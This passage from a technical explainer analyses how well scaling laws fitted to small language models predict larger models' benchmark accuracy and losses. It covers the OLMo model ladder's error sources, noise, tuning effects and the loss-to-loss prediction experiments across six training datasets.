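- It replaces each loss and each accuracy by a moving average over five checkpoints. Smoothing both keeps the pairs matched.
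- It adds an artificial point with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%.

The added point is correct by definition, because a model with zero loss gives every right answer a probability of 1 and so makes no mistakes. The point is meant to prevent an absurd fitted curve when the data are noisy or the small models have barely begun to do well. In those cases, the small models' results give little indication of how high the curve should go.

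Least squares gives the artificial point considerable weight, even though it is only one of 1,400 points. A curve that misses it by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors. On MMLU, the ladder points are typically about 0.2 percentage points off the curve, and 1,400 errors of that size add less than 0.006. The best ladder model has an MMLU loss of about 1.0, and the 7B target's loss is below 0.8. The target therefore lies between the ladder and the artificial point, where the curve depends on both.

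### A forecast for MMLU

For MMLU, the published formula for step 1 is

L(N, D) = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45.

The 7B target has 6.89 × 10⁹ parameters, not counting embeddings, and 3.95 × 10¹² training tokens.

| Part of the loss | Calculation | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Size term | 38.07/(6.89 × 10⁹)^0.23 | 0.208 |
| Data term | 100.09/(3.95 × 10¹²)^0.24 | 0.095 |
| Irreducible loss | constant | 0.450 |
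| Predicted task loss | sum | 0.753 |

The size term is more than twice the data term, as expected for a heavily over-trained model. Doubling the parameters would lower the predicted loss by 0.031, compared with 0.015 for doubling the tokens.

At a loss of 0.753, the MMLU sigmoid with its published constants gives an accuracy of about 51.5%. That is about three points above the 48.4% that the team forecast with the same formulas. The model scored 49.0%.

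Rounding can explain the difference. The team's forecasts for the 7B and 13B models differ by 2.9 points, and their predicted losses differ by about 0.035, so in this region an extra 0.01 of loss lowers accuracy by roughly 0.8 points. A gap of three points then corresponds to about 0.04 of loss. An exponent printed as 0.23 could be anything from 0.225 to 0.235. Since 6.89 billion to the power of 0.005 is 1.12, the size term could be 12% larger than the value computed from the printed constants. The data term could likewise be 16% larger. With both exponents at the low end of their ranges, the predicted loss is 0.793 and the accuracy about 48%.

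We can check this explanation against the ladder's 1.3B model with the longest training. The printed formula gives it a loss of 0.94, but the measured loss was about 1.0. We can infer the measured loss because the team reports that the standard deviation over the last ten checkpoints was 0.0026, or 0.26% of the mean. An error of around 6% is too large to come from the real fit, whose average error on the ladder was 0.46% for MMLU. If the exponents are 0.226 and 0.236, which round to the printed values, the formula gives a loss of 0.99 for this model and 0.784 for the 7B target, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 49%. Other exponents are possible, and the other constants are rounded too, but a small change of this kind corrects both results.

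Besiroglu and colleagues had found the same problem in the Chinchilla paper. Anyone who wants to reuse a published scaling law needs the constants to three or four significant digits, or the original data.

At very high loss, the MMLU sigmoid approaches an accuracy of 26%, which looks sensible because guessing among four options gives 25%. The formula does not contain the number of options, so the 26% comes from fitting the small models' scores.

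### Compute instead of size and data

Bhagia and colleagues also tested whether they could simplify step 1 by using only the total compute C:

L(C) = A/C^α + E.

This version has three constants instead of five. Like Meta's first step, it suits compute-optimal models but leaves out the effect of over-training. The printed MMLU constants give a loss of 0.753 for the 7B target and 0.733 for a 37-billion-parameter model trained on 740 billion tokens, which would use the same compute. That difference corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

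The simpler formula fitted the ladder less closely on every test. For the 7B target, its error in the predicted MMLU loss was 4.3%, compared with 1.3% for the formula with N and D. But the simpler formula did so much better on ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy that its average error over the eight tests was lower (4.4% against 5.2%). The team kept N and D mainly because there was no reason to expect a formula that ignores over-training to work for over-trained models in general.

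### Other losses, or none

Three further experiments changed what stands between the two steps.

The first variant replaced task loss with the loss on held-out web text from C4, the same intermediate quantity Gadre's group had used. A model's C4 loss is the same for every test, so step 1 needs only one fit, and only the sigmoid differs between tests. A large body of ordinary text also gives a steadier measurement than the answers to a few hundred questions. But a model can improve on web text without improving equally on school science.

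Because task loss ignores the wrong options, the team's second experiment used a task cross-entropy, or TaskCE, that includes them all. If L₁ to L₄ are the losses of the four options and the first is correct,

TaskCE = −ln( e^(−L₁) / (e^(−L₁) + e^(−L₂) + e^(−L₃) + e^(−L₄)) ).

The fraction turns the four losses into shares that add up to one, and TaskCE is low when the correct option has a large share. If the correct option has a loss of 0.75 and the others have losses of 0.95, 1.05 and 1.15, the correct option's share is 31% and TaskCE is 1.17. A model that cannot tell the options apart gives each a share of 25%, for a TaskCE of 1.39.

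On some tests, measured TaskCE predicted accuracy more reliably than task loss did, but TaskCE itself was hard to predict. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, step 1 missed by 4 to 5%, and step 2 magnified the error. The invented example suggests why. The model answers the question correctly and by a clear margin, yet its TaskCE is only 0.22 below that of a guessing model. Losses per byte usually differ by a few tenths, so a large range of accuracies corresponds to a narrow range of TaskCE, and a 5% error covers more than a quarter of the distance in the example. The Chinchilla formula may also have the wrong shape, because it rises without limit as models shrink, whereas TaskCE levels off near 1.39 once a model is guessing among four options.

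In the third experiment the team did without an intermediate loss and inserted the first formula into the second:

Acc(N, D) = a/(1 + exp(−(A/N^α + B/D^β + E))) + b.

The two separate steps have nine constants. In the combined formula, k merges into A, B and E, and L₀ merges into E, which leaves seven. All seven have to be fitted to sixteen accuracies, because the 1,400 intermediate checkpoints are no longer usable. The combined formula predicts accuracy from N and D, and a half-trained model's accuracy, like its loss, is wrong for its D. The combined function is also harder to optimise. Its forecast for the 7B target was worse than the two-step forecast on four of the eight tests, and its fitted curve for CommonsenseQA was degenerate.

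The table compares the chained relative errors of the four versions.

| Intermediate quantity | MMLU, 7B | MMLU, 13B | Average of eight tests, 7B | Average of eight tests, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 1.3% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| C4 loss | 2.2% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| TaskCE | 18.3% | 20.2% | 8.2% | 7.9% |
| None (single step) | 5.6% | 7.1% | 6.8% | 7.1% |

Task loss was best on MMLU, which the team cared about most, but C4 loss had the lower average error for both targets, mostly because of the two ARC tests. Bhagia and colleagues justify choosing task loss by the size of MMLU and HellaSwag, where it was more accurate than C4 loss. These two benchmarks have the most questions, so luck affects their scores the least.

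That is a reasonable argument, but the team made the comparison on the same two target models for which it reports its errors. A developer planning a new model would have to choose between task loss and C4 loss before seeing any target. The developer could fit both versions to the three smaller sizes, predict the accuracy of the 1.3B models, and keep whichever version does better on each test. The ladder already contains everything needed for this, but a version that predicts better over such a small increase in size may not do so at 7 billion parameters.

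## How large the ladder's errors are, and where they come from

Bhagia and colleagues report that their ladder predicted both target models' accuracy to within 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. On the other four tests, the average error was 6.9 points, and over all eight it was about 4 points.

The table gives the relative errors in task loss (step 1) and in accuracy (chained).

| Test | Step 1, 7B | Step 1, 13B | Chained, 7B | Chained, 13B |
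|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 18.5% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 9.4% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

An error in points is never larger than the relative error, because no model scores above 100%. On MMLU, the forecasts missed by 0.6 points for the 7B target and 0.3 for the 13B. On PIQA, they can have missed by at most 1.1 points. On HellaSwag, the forecast for the 13B model missed by 2.1 points, so the claim that errors stay within 2 points holds there only after rounding.

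On ARC-Challenge, the forecasts missed by 10.4 and 11.1 points. Dividing these by the relative errors gives measured accuracies of about 62% and 63%, so each forecast missed by several times the gap between the two models. If both misses were in the same direction, the predicted gap was off by only 0.7 points. A ladder can therefore predict the difference between two models from the same family with a much smaller error than it has on either score.

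Using C4 loss instead of task loss lowers the average error to 2.17 points for the 7B target and 3.23 points for the 13B target. The team still preferred task loss because it predicted MMLU better. C4 loss has the lower average error only because of the two ARC tests, which gives some support to that choice. Without those tests, the average relative error for the 7B target is 3.4% with task loss and 3.6% with C4 loss, and for the 13B target it is 3.3% with task loss and 6.2% with C4 loss.

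### From an error in loss to an error in accuracy

The step-2 sigmoid can be written as Acc = a·s + b, where

s = 1/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))).

The slope of s is k·s(1 − s). For a small error ΔL in the predicted loss, the error in accuracy is therefore

ΔAcc ≈ |a|·k·s(1 − s)·ΔL.

The product s(1 − s) reaches its maximum of 1/4 at the midpoint of the curve, where s is 1/2. It approaches zero near the floor and the ceiling, so errors in loss there hardly affect the predicted accuracy.

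The next table applies the formula to two forecasts, assuming that both curves approach 100% at low loss and level off at high loss, at 26% for MMLU and 25% for HellaSwag. The values of k follow from the curves' slopes, which are about 0.8 points per 0.01 of loss near the MMLU targets and 2.3 points per 0.01 in the steepest part of the HellaSwag curve.

| | MMLU, 7B target | HellaSwag, 13B target |
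|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 49% | about 84% |
| Height of the curve, \|a\| | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Steepness, k | about 5 | about 12 |
| s | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| s(1 − s) | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy change per 0.01 of loss | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |

The step-1 error on MMLU was 1.3% of a loss of about 0.78, or 0.010. For an error of that size, the formula predicts an accuracy error of 0.8 points, close to the actual 0.6. For the 13B target, a step-1 error of 0.2% should produce an accuracy error of about 0.1 points, but the actual error was 0.3.

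HellaSwag is almost twice as sensitive to errors in the predicted loss, even though the 13B model is already high on the curve. An error of 0.014 would produce the whole 2.1-point miss. The HellaSwag forecasts were good despite this sensitivity because step 1 was very accurate.

Larger errors in loss cause large errors in predicted accuracy on either curve. If a model's task loss is 0.8, an error of 7% (the size of the one on ARC-Challenge) is 0.056. That changes the predicted accuracy by 4.5 points at the MMLU slope, and by almost 13 points in the steep middle of the HellaSwag curve.

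### Which step goes wrong

If f is the fitted sigmoid, the chained error splits exactly into two parts:

f(predicted loss) − true accuracy = [f(measured loss) − true accuracy] + [f(predicted loss) − f(measured loss)].

The first bracket is the step-2 error, and the second is the step-1 error after the sigmoid has converted it into accuracy. Each can be positive or negative, so they can add up or cancel.

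Errors in the two steps offset each other on WinoGrande and BoolQ, the two tests the team left out. On WinoGrande, this cut an error of 23.7% in step 2 to 8.9% for the whole chain. Suppose a sigmoid predicts accuracy 8 points too high at a model's true loss, but step 1 overestimates the loss by enough to lower the prediction by 7 points. The forecast is then off by only one point, although neither formula is accurate. A developer who saw only the chained error would trust this forecast, but the errors might not cancel for the next target model.

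Something similar may have happened on CommonsenseQA. Step 1 missed the 13B model's loss by 18.5%, the largest error in the table, yet the final forecast was off by only 4.7%. Either the curve is nearly flat at that point or an error in step 2 offset most of the step 1 error. Either way, the 4.7% error is not evidence that the team can predict CommonsenseQA loss.

On OpenBookQA, by contrast, nearly all of the error must come from the sigmoid. Step 1 predicted both losses to within 1.3%, but the predicted accuracies were off by 10.6% and 7.8%. The test has only 500 questions, and its points scatter widely around the curve.

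The errors on the ARC tests are harder to explain, but they more likely come from the formula for task loss than from the tests' high variance, which is the explanation Bhagia's team gives. Step 1 missed by 7 to 16% on these tests, and by much less when the team replaced N and D with total compute. High variance would make the accuracies hard to predict by any method, but they were evidently not too noisy to predict from C4 loss. With C4 loss as the intermediate quantity, the same ladder predicted the 7B model's accuracy to within 1.4% on ARC-Challenge and 1.2% on ARC-Easy. For the 13B model, the errors were 3.9% and 1.9%. Two target models from one family are too few to be sure, since the predictions from C4 loss could have been close by chance.

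The single-step fit predicts accuracy directly from N and D. Bhagia and colleagues call it less robust than the two-step method, but elsewhere they suggest that it may be good enough for tests with little noise, such as HellaSwag and PIQA.

The single-step method had larger errors than the two-step method on MMLU, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, and smaller errors on the other four benchmarks. This split was the same for both target models. The two-step method has the lower average error mainly because of MMLU and ARC-Challenge. On HellaSwag, the single-step method was off by less than 1% for both models. The degenerate CommonsenseQA curve still came within 5.1% of the 7B model's accuracy, which is another reason not to judge a fit by its error on one target model.

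### Noise as a warning sign

Bhagia's team looked for a way to tell, before training the target model, which forecasts to distrust. They took the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder run, the 1.3B model trained on 256 billion tokens, and calculated the standard deviation of the task loss and of the accuracy, each as a percentage of its mean.

| | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of task loss | 0.26% | 0.34% |
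| Spread of accuracy | 0.28% | 2.51% |
| Chained error, 7B target | 1.3% | 10.6% |
| Chained error, 13B target | 0.7% | 7.8% |

The spread in accuracy across the ten checkpoints is about one point on OpenBookQA, or five questions changing between right and wrong, and about a tenth of a point on MMLU. Measuring it needs no extra training, because the checkpoints already exist. It slightly exaggerates the noise, since the model is still improving a little over those checkpoints.

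Across ten tests (the eight plus BoolQ and WinoGrande), the spread of the loss had a correlation with the step-2 error of 0.82 for the 7B target and 0.86 for the 13B target. If spread and error were unrelated, a correlation of 0.82 would turn up about four times in a thousand, so the relationship is probably not due to chance.

Ten tests are too few to show precisely how strong the relationship is. The usual 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.96. One or two extreme tests can also produce much of a correlation in such a small sample, and WinoGrande, with its step-2 error of 23.7%, is an obvious candidate. The second correlation adds little evidence because it uses the same ten noise values and the same ten fitted curves. The correlation also concerns only step 2, so a test whose loss has little noise can still have a large error in step 1.

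*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on 30 tests, including mathematics and programming. It fitted the two steps to the final checkpoints of the ladder models and predicted the 13B target. It measured noise as the spread over the target's last 30 checkpoints, taken 1,000 training steps apart. This noise had a correlation of 0.65 with the forecast error, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.82. Because noise accounts for only about 43% of the variation in error between tests, it is a useful warning of forecast error but a poor substitute for checking the forecast.

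Even this correlation may be partly an artifact of how the two quantities are calculated. The spread and the error are both percentages of the model's score, so both tend to be large on tests where the model scores low.

The spread in scores between the late checkpoints of one run seems to reflect how much scores would vary if the whole run were repeated. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with about a billion parameters, ten with different starting values and ten with the training text in a different order. Tests whose scores varied more between these runs also varied more between the late checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer can therefore estimate the variation between runs from a single run.

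Noise in the target's score also limits how accurate a developer can expect a prediction to be. If the score moves by 2% from one checkpoint to the next, no method can reliably predict the last checkpoint's score to within less than 2%, though a single forecast may land closer by chance. Heineman's group found errors of around 2 to 3% on MMLU, Social IQa, TriviaQA and MBPP+ (a programming test), four tests with quite different amounts of noise. An error of that size probably reflects a real fault in the fitted curve if the test has little noise, but on a noisy test chance could have made the error larger or smaller.

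Bhagia's team had reported an error of 0.7% on MMLU. The later fit used a somewhat different set-up, and that was enough to raise the error to 2 to 3%. The 0.7% is therefore better read as a lucky result than as a measure of the method's precision.

### How many questions a test needs

A short test adds another kind of noise. If a model answers a randomly drawn question correctly with probability p, its score on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of about 50%, that is 2.2 percentage points on OpenBookQA's 500 questions and 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,042. For a score of 62% on ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions, it is 1.4 points.

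These figures overstate how much test size affects a forecast. The ladder models and the target answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises all their scores together, and the fitted curve partly accounts for this. The remaining sampling error comes from chance in how individual models answer borderline questions. Even with the full standard error, test size could explain much of the miss on OpenBookQA but not the miss on ARC-Challenge, which is more than seven standard errors.

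Bhagia and colleagues hope to reduce noise by enlarging the test sets. That would help with OpenBookQA, but it would not correct a loss formula that curves in the wrong direction.

### Smaller ladders and larger targets

The ladder with 0.1% of the 7B target's compute had a 12% error on MMLU, which amounts to six points of accuracy. It contained only the six or so runs that used the least compute, with 190 or 370 million parameters. Step 1 has five constants, so six runs barely determine them. The smallest models also have the highest losses, so the sigmoid is fitted to little except its floor and the artificial point at zero loss.

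On the two ARC tests, the forecasts got slightly better with less compute. The team suspects this is noise. But if the loss formula has the wrong shape for these tests, more data would not necessarily improve the forecasts, and a poorly determined fit could be more accurate by chance.

Increasing the target's size raised the error less than shrinking the ladder did. The 13B model took about 2.4 times as much compute as the 7B, yet the average relative error rose only from 5.9% to 6.1%. This may be because most of the loss range that step 2 has to extrapolate over lies between the ladder and the 7B model. On MMLU, the best ladder model has a loss of about 1.0, the 7B target about 0.78 and the 13B about 0.75.

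OLMo 2 also includes a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The ladder used less than half a percent as much compute as that run. With the exponents that best fit the ladder, the MMLU formula predicts a loss of about 0.71 for the 32B model, only 0.04 lower than for the 13B. The sigmoid converts this drop into a gain of three or four points of accuracy. A sevenfold increase in compute over the 7B model therefore moves the forecast a fairly short way along the curve, so a curve that is accurate at 7B is unlikely to be far off at 32B. This reasoning doesn't apply to ARC-Challenge, where the curve was already wrong at 7B. Bhagia and colleagues leave other model families and models of 70 billion parameters or more to future work.

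### The multiple-choice format

All these errors are for ranked classification. In multiple-choice format, where the ladder models score near chance, the team needed data from the first 25 to 50% of the target's own training run to forecast its scores.

For the 7B target, that is 8 to 16 times the compute used for the whole ladder. Such a forecast comes too late to help a developer decide whether to start the run, though it could still help them decide whether to finish it. The delay is consistent with Gu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, whose multiple-choice score rose above chance only well into training.

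A newer method makes the test easier so that small models can score on it. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each token of the answer, then extrapolate to no help. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted a 10²³-operation model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to within 3 points. An ordinary fit to the same small models predicted a score 13 points too low.

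### Badly tuned small models

Besides noise and test size, which affect the measurements, the small models' training settings can cause errors if they suit those models less well than the target's settings suit the target. Bhagia's team set the ladder's batch sizes and learning rates by a rule rather than searching for the best values at each size.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a search matters. They predicted pretraining loss, not accuracy, and used far smaller models than the ladder's. They fitted a Chinchilla-type formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model with 268 million. For each size, they tried random combinations of seven settings, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and kept the best results.

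With 4 combinations of settings per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the poor settings still added too much noise for a reliable fit. The law appeared with 64 but extrapolated weakly, and it was accurate only with 256. Other choices that researchers often argue about, such as whether to count embeddings as parameters, made little difference. But lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%, so Bhagia's team had good reason to train the 7B model on an extra 50 billion tokens with a falling learning rate.

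This many runs are feasible only because the models are tiny. If training text grows in proportion to model size, a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or about 65,000 with 4 million.

Larger models are easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The smallest ladder model has 190 million parameters, so it should be easier to tune than any of the models in Lourie's fit. But 0.1 is a wide margin for this purpose, because an error of that size in task loss would move the MMLU forecast by about 8 points.

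The effect of poor settings on the ladder's forecast depends on whether the increase in loss varies with model size. If poor settings raised every model's loss by the same amount, including the target's, the fitted E would absorb the increase and the forecast would be unaffected. If they raised small models' loss most, the fit would exaggerate the benefit of size and predict too low a loss for the target. Bhagia and colleagues did not test for this. The 13B target provides a partial check, because its peak learning rate is three times the 7B's and doesn't follow the rule used to set the ladder models' rates. The forecasts for it were about as good as those for the 7B.

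Even with careful tuning, extrapolations from small models can disagree. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of the four small model sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged farther from it, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

An invented example shows how this happens. One law is L = 0.45 + 0.55·x^(−0.1) and the other is L = 0.55 + 0.45·x^(−0.1171), where x is a model's compute divided by that of the largest of the small models.

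| Compute, x | Loss if E = 0.45 | Loss if E = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1.322 | 1.322 |
| 1/10 | 1.142 | 1.139 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.797 | 0.812 |
| 10,000 | 0.669 | 0.703 |

The two laws differ by at most about 0.3% among the small models. The ladder's average fitting error on MMLU was 0.46%, so sixteen runs were not enough to distinguish them reliably. At 100 times the compute, roughly the distance from the largest ladder run to the 7B target, the laws differ by 0.015, which corresponds to a little over one point on MMLU. At 10,000 times the compute, the difference is about three points.

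Lourie's group concludes that a scaling law fitted to small models is most trustworthy close to the data it was fitted to, and advises against choosing between designs by their extrapolated final loss. When they compared two ways of arranging a network's layers, which one was predicted to do better at very large scale depended on whether they gave each design its own irreducible loss or made the two share one.

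## Predicting one loss from another: the Harvard experiments

A model ladder applies to only one training dataset, so a developer who changes the dataset has to train the small models again. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, most of them at Harvard University, looked for a way to reuse the earlier runs. They plotted models' losses against each other instead of against model size and amount of data, and found that the points fell close to simple curves. A developer can use such a curve to convert a scaling law for one dataset into a law for another, or to estimate a model's loss on a benchmark from its pretraining loss.

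### 528 models on six datasets

The team trained 88 models on each of six datasets:

- FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages
- FineWeb-Edu, the educational pages from FineWeb
- SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama without duplicates
- SmolLM Corpus, which combines educational web pages, synthetic textbooks and some code
- ProofPile 2, which contains mathematical and scientific text
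- StarCoder, which contains only program code

The models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and each run used between 2 × 10¹⁷ and 4.84 × 10¹⁹ operations. To test extrapolation, the team also trained one model with 3.3 billion parameters on each of the six datasets, using 10²¹ operations per model, about 20 times the compute of the largest earlier run. The team did not use these six models to fit the curves.

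All the models used the same tokenizer, so the team could measure loss in nats per token. The learning rate peaked at 0.001 for every model size, then fell for the rest of the run. The team used only the final loss of each run. They measured loss on eleven benchmarks: seven tests, including HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and four groups of MMLU subjects. As in the ladder, benchmark loss is the loss on the correct answer, and the prompt doesn't list the options.

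### The shifted power law

All the curves have the form

L₁ ≈ K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + offset.

L₀ is the known loss and L₁ is the predicted loss. E₀ is the irreducible part of L₀, so the bracket contains the reducible part. The team used this curve in three ways.

| Use | Models | Known loss | Predicted loss | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Two models with the same N and D, trained on texts 0 and 1 | Model 0 on text 0 | Model 1 on text 1 | E₁, the irreducible loss of text 1 |
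| Train-to-test | One model, trained on text 0 | Its loss on text 0 | Its loss on text 1, which can be a benchmark | E(1\|0), the transfer offset |
| Test-to-test | Two models with the same N and D, trained on texts 0 and 1 | Model 0 on benchmark 2 | Model 1 on benchmark 2 | E(2\|1) |

In the test-to-test version, the bracket subtracts E(2|0) instead of E₀, because the known loss is itself a loss on a benchmark.

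The transfer offset E(1|0) is the loss on text 1 that would remain for an ideal model of text 0. It reflects both how unpredictable text 1 is and how much it differs from the training text. To estimate it, the team measured the text 1 loss of all 88 models trained on text 0, fitted a scaling law to these losses and took its constant term. The E values come from separate fits like this one, so each loss-to-loss curve has only two constants left to fit, K and κ.

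### What K and κ mean

Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(L₁ − offset) = ln K + κ·ln(L₀ − E₀).

K is the reducible loss on the predicted side when the reducible loss on the known side is 1 nat. The exponent κ describes how fast the predicted side's reducible loss falls relative to the known side's. If κ is 1, halving one reducible loss halves the other.

For train-to-train curves from FineWeb-Edu, the team found these values:

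| Other training text | κ | K | E₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.17 |
| SlimPajama | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.97 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.53 |
| ProofPile 2 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 1.32 |
| StarCoder | 1.10 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

FineWeb-Edu has an irreducible loss of 1.97, so a model trained on it that has a loss of 2.47 has a reducible loss of 0.50. The curve then gives a loss of 0.63 × 0.50^1.10 + 0.85 = 1.14 for an equally large model trained on the same number of StarCoder tokens.

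Across all pairs of datasets, κ ranges from 0.88 to 1.13. Both extremes come from StarCoder and SlimPajama, because swapping the two datasets turns κ into 1/κ. Halving the reducible loss on one dataset therefore lowers it by 46 to 54% on the other. The relationship is close to a straight line, but the team reports that straight-line fits extrapolated substantially worse. K varies more, from 0.55 to 1.72, so datasets differ more in the amount of reducible loss for a model of a given size than in how quickly that loss falls.

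Train-to-test curves between pretraining texts are also mostly near-linear. The exceptions are models trained on text with little or no code and tested on pure code, where κ is above 1. As such a model gets better at English, each further improvement in English lowers its loss on code by less. The curves also end well above the irreducible loss of the test text, even for datasets as similar as SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus, so no amount of scale fully makes up for missing training data.

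The curve bends much more for benchmarks. The next table uses the fitted constants for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, and the losses in its last three columns are calculated from the formula. The team's scaling law gives a pretraining loss of roughly 2.2 for the 3.3-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | κ | K | Transfer offset | Loss at 3.4 | Loss at 2.8 | Loss at 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
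| HellaSwag | 1.08 | 0.93 | 2.12 | 3.49 | 2.88 | 2.31 |
| MMLU, humanities | 0.96 | 1.14 | 2.79 | 4.40 | 3.74 | 3.07 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.53 | 2.35 | 1.41 | 4.25 | 3.54 | 2.49 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.36 | 4.68 | 0.07 | 5.39 | 4.45 | 2.83 |

On ARC-Easy, the first drop of 0.6 in pretraining loss lowers the benchmark loss by 0.9, and the next drop of 0.6 lowers it by 1.6. Brandfonbrener's team calls this pattern increasing returns. It occurs whenever κ is below 1, which was usually the case for benchmarks. The team suspects that material like ARC-Easy is rare in the training text, so only larger or longer-trained models learn it. The returns increase per unit of pretraining loss but not per unit of compute, because each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

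The fitted κ of 0.36 is somewhat uncertain because it depends on the offset of 0.07, which is extrapolated from models with far higher losses. An offset of 0.07 means that an ideal model of educational web pages would give each token of a correct ARC-Easy answer a probability of about 93%. If the true offset is higher, the fitted κ is too low and the real curve is straighter.

Test-to-test curves show how much the training text affects loss on one benchmark. When a model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a HellaSwag loss of 2.62, the fitted curves predict a loss of 2.55 for its counterpart trained on FineWeb and 3.46 for the one trained on StarCoder. These curves were noisier because both losses come from a benchmark.

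### Turning one scaling law into another

To carry a scaling law from one dataset to another, the team needed a formula that keeps its form when the curve is applied to it. It took the formula of Kaplan's group and added an irreducible loss:

L(N, D) = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β.

Write this law for text 0 and insert it into the train-to-train curve. E₀ cancels, which leaves

L₁ = E₁ + K·((A₀/N)^(α₀/β₀) + B₀/D)^(κβ₀).

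The outer exponent is now κβ₀, so β₁ = κβ₀. The ratio α/β inside the bracket has not changed, so α₁ = κα₀. Moving K inside the bracket turns it into a factor K^(1/(κβ₀)) on both terms, which gives

A₁ = K^(1/(κα₀))·A₀ and B₁ = K^(1/(κβ₀))·B₀.

The result is a law of the same form with new constants. As a check, the table uses the published values to compare the FineWeb-Edu law, translated to StarCoder with κ = 1.10 and K = 0.63, with the law the team fitted directly to its 88 StarCoder models.

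| Constant | FineWeb-Edu | Translated to StarCoder | Fitted to StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| β | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| A | 6.7 × 10⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁷ |
| B | 8.9 × 10⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 3.8 × 10⁸ |

The agreement is good for two datasets with so little in common, but K and κ also come from the StarCoder models, so it is not a forecast.

### One best model size for every dataset?

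The curve has a surprising consequence for compute-optimal training. L₁ rises whenever L₀ rises. Among all the models that a budget C can pay for, the one with the lowest L₀ must therefore also have the lowest L₁, so the best size is the same for both datasets. This argument does not depend on any particular scaling law. In the team's formula, the best size is

N* = (GC/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = αA^(α/β)/(βB).

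Translation multiplies α and β by the same κ, and it multiplies A^(α/β) and B by a common factor, so N* does not change. The same reasoning, applied to train-to-test curves, implies that the best model size for pretraining loss is also the best for every benchmark.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this a strong conclusion and say that it roughly holds for their six datasets. In their separate fits, the exponent of C in N* is between 0.50 and 0.52. But when they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the same models, the exponent was 0.50 for four datasets, 0.46 for ProofPile 2 and 0.45 for StarCoder. With exponents of 0.45 and 0.50, the ratio between the best sizes changes by about 26% for every hundredfold increase in compute. The support for a common best size therefore depends partly on which formula they fit.

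Later evidence is mixed. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared several methods of selecting web text from two large pools. The best ratio was about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for every method, with no clear trend as compute grew.

Code seems to need more training tokens per parameter than ordinary text. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on code, then three more with 5.36 × 10²¹ operations each. The loss was 0.2568 at 20 tokens per parameter, 0.2538 at 150 and 0.2585 at 424, so the best ratio at this budget is far above the usual 20. Luo's team did not train matching models on ordinary text, so their comparison with natural language relies on earlier fits.

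*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. It measured the same models' losses on the answers to knowledge questions and to programming tasks. At a given compute budget, the knowledge questions favoured larger models and the programming tasks favoured more training text. Some of this difference came from the training mixture, but it remained when the team compared the two skills at equal shares of relevant data. A single rising curve therefore cannot link the two losses exactly, because if it did, the same model size would be best for both.

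The loss-to-loss curve can still predict well, because loss changes little near the best size. Under the fitted law for FineWeb-Edu, a model 50% larger than the best one for 4.84 × 10¹⁹ operations has a loss about 0.016 nats higher, a difference of less than 1%. In Luo's experiment, choosing 20 tokens per parameter instead of 150 raised the loss by 1.2%. A developer can therefore trust the curve more for estimating loss than for choosing a model's size.

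### Why the Chinchilla formula does not survive

Applying the same curve to the Chinchilla law gives

L₁ = E₁ + K·(A/N^α + B/D^β)^κ.

If κ is 1, K multiplies both terms and the result is another Chinchilla law. For any other κ, the result is no longer a sum of a size term and a data term. With κ = 2, for example, squaring the bracket adds a term containing their product. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which is zero for any such sum, is here proportional to κ(κ − 1).

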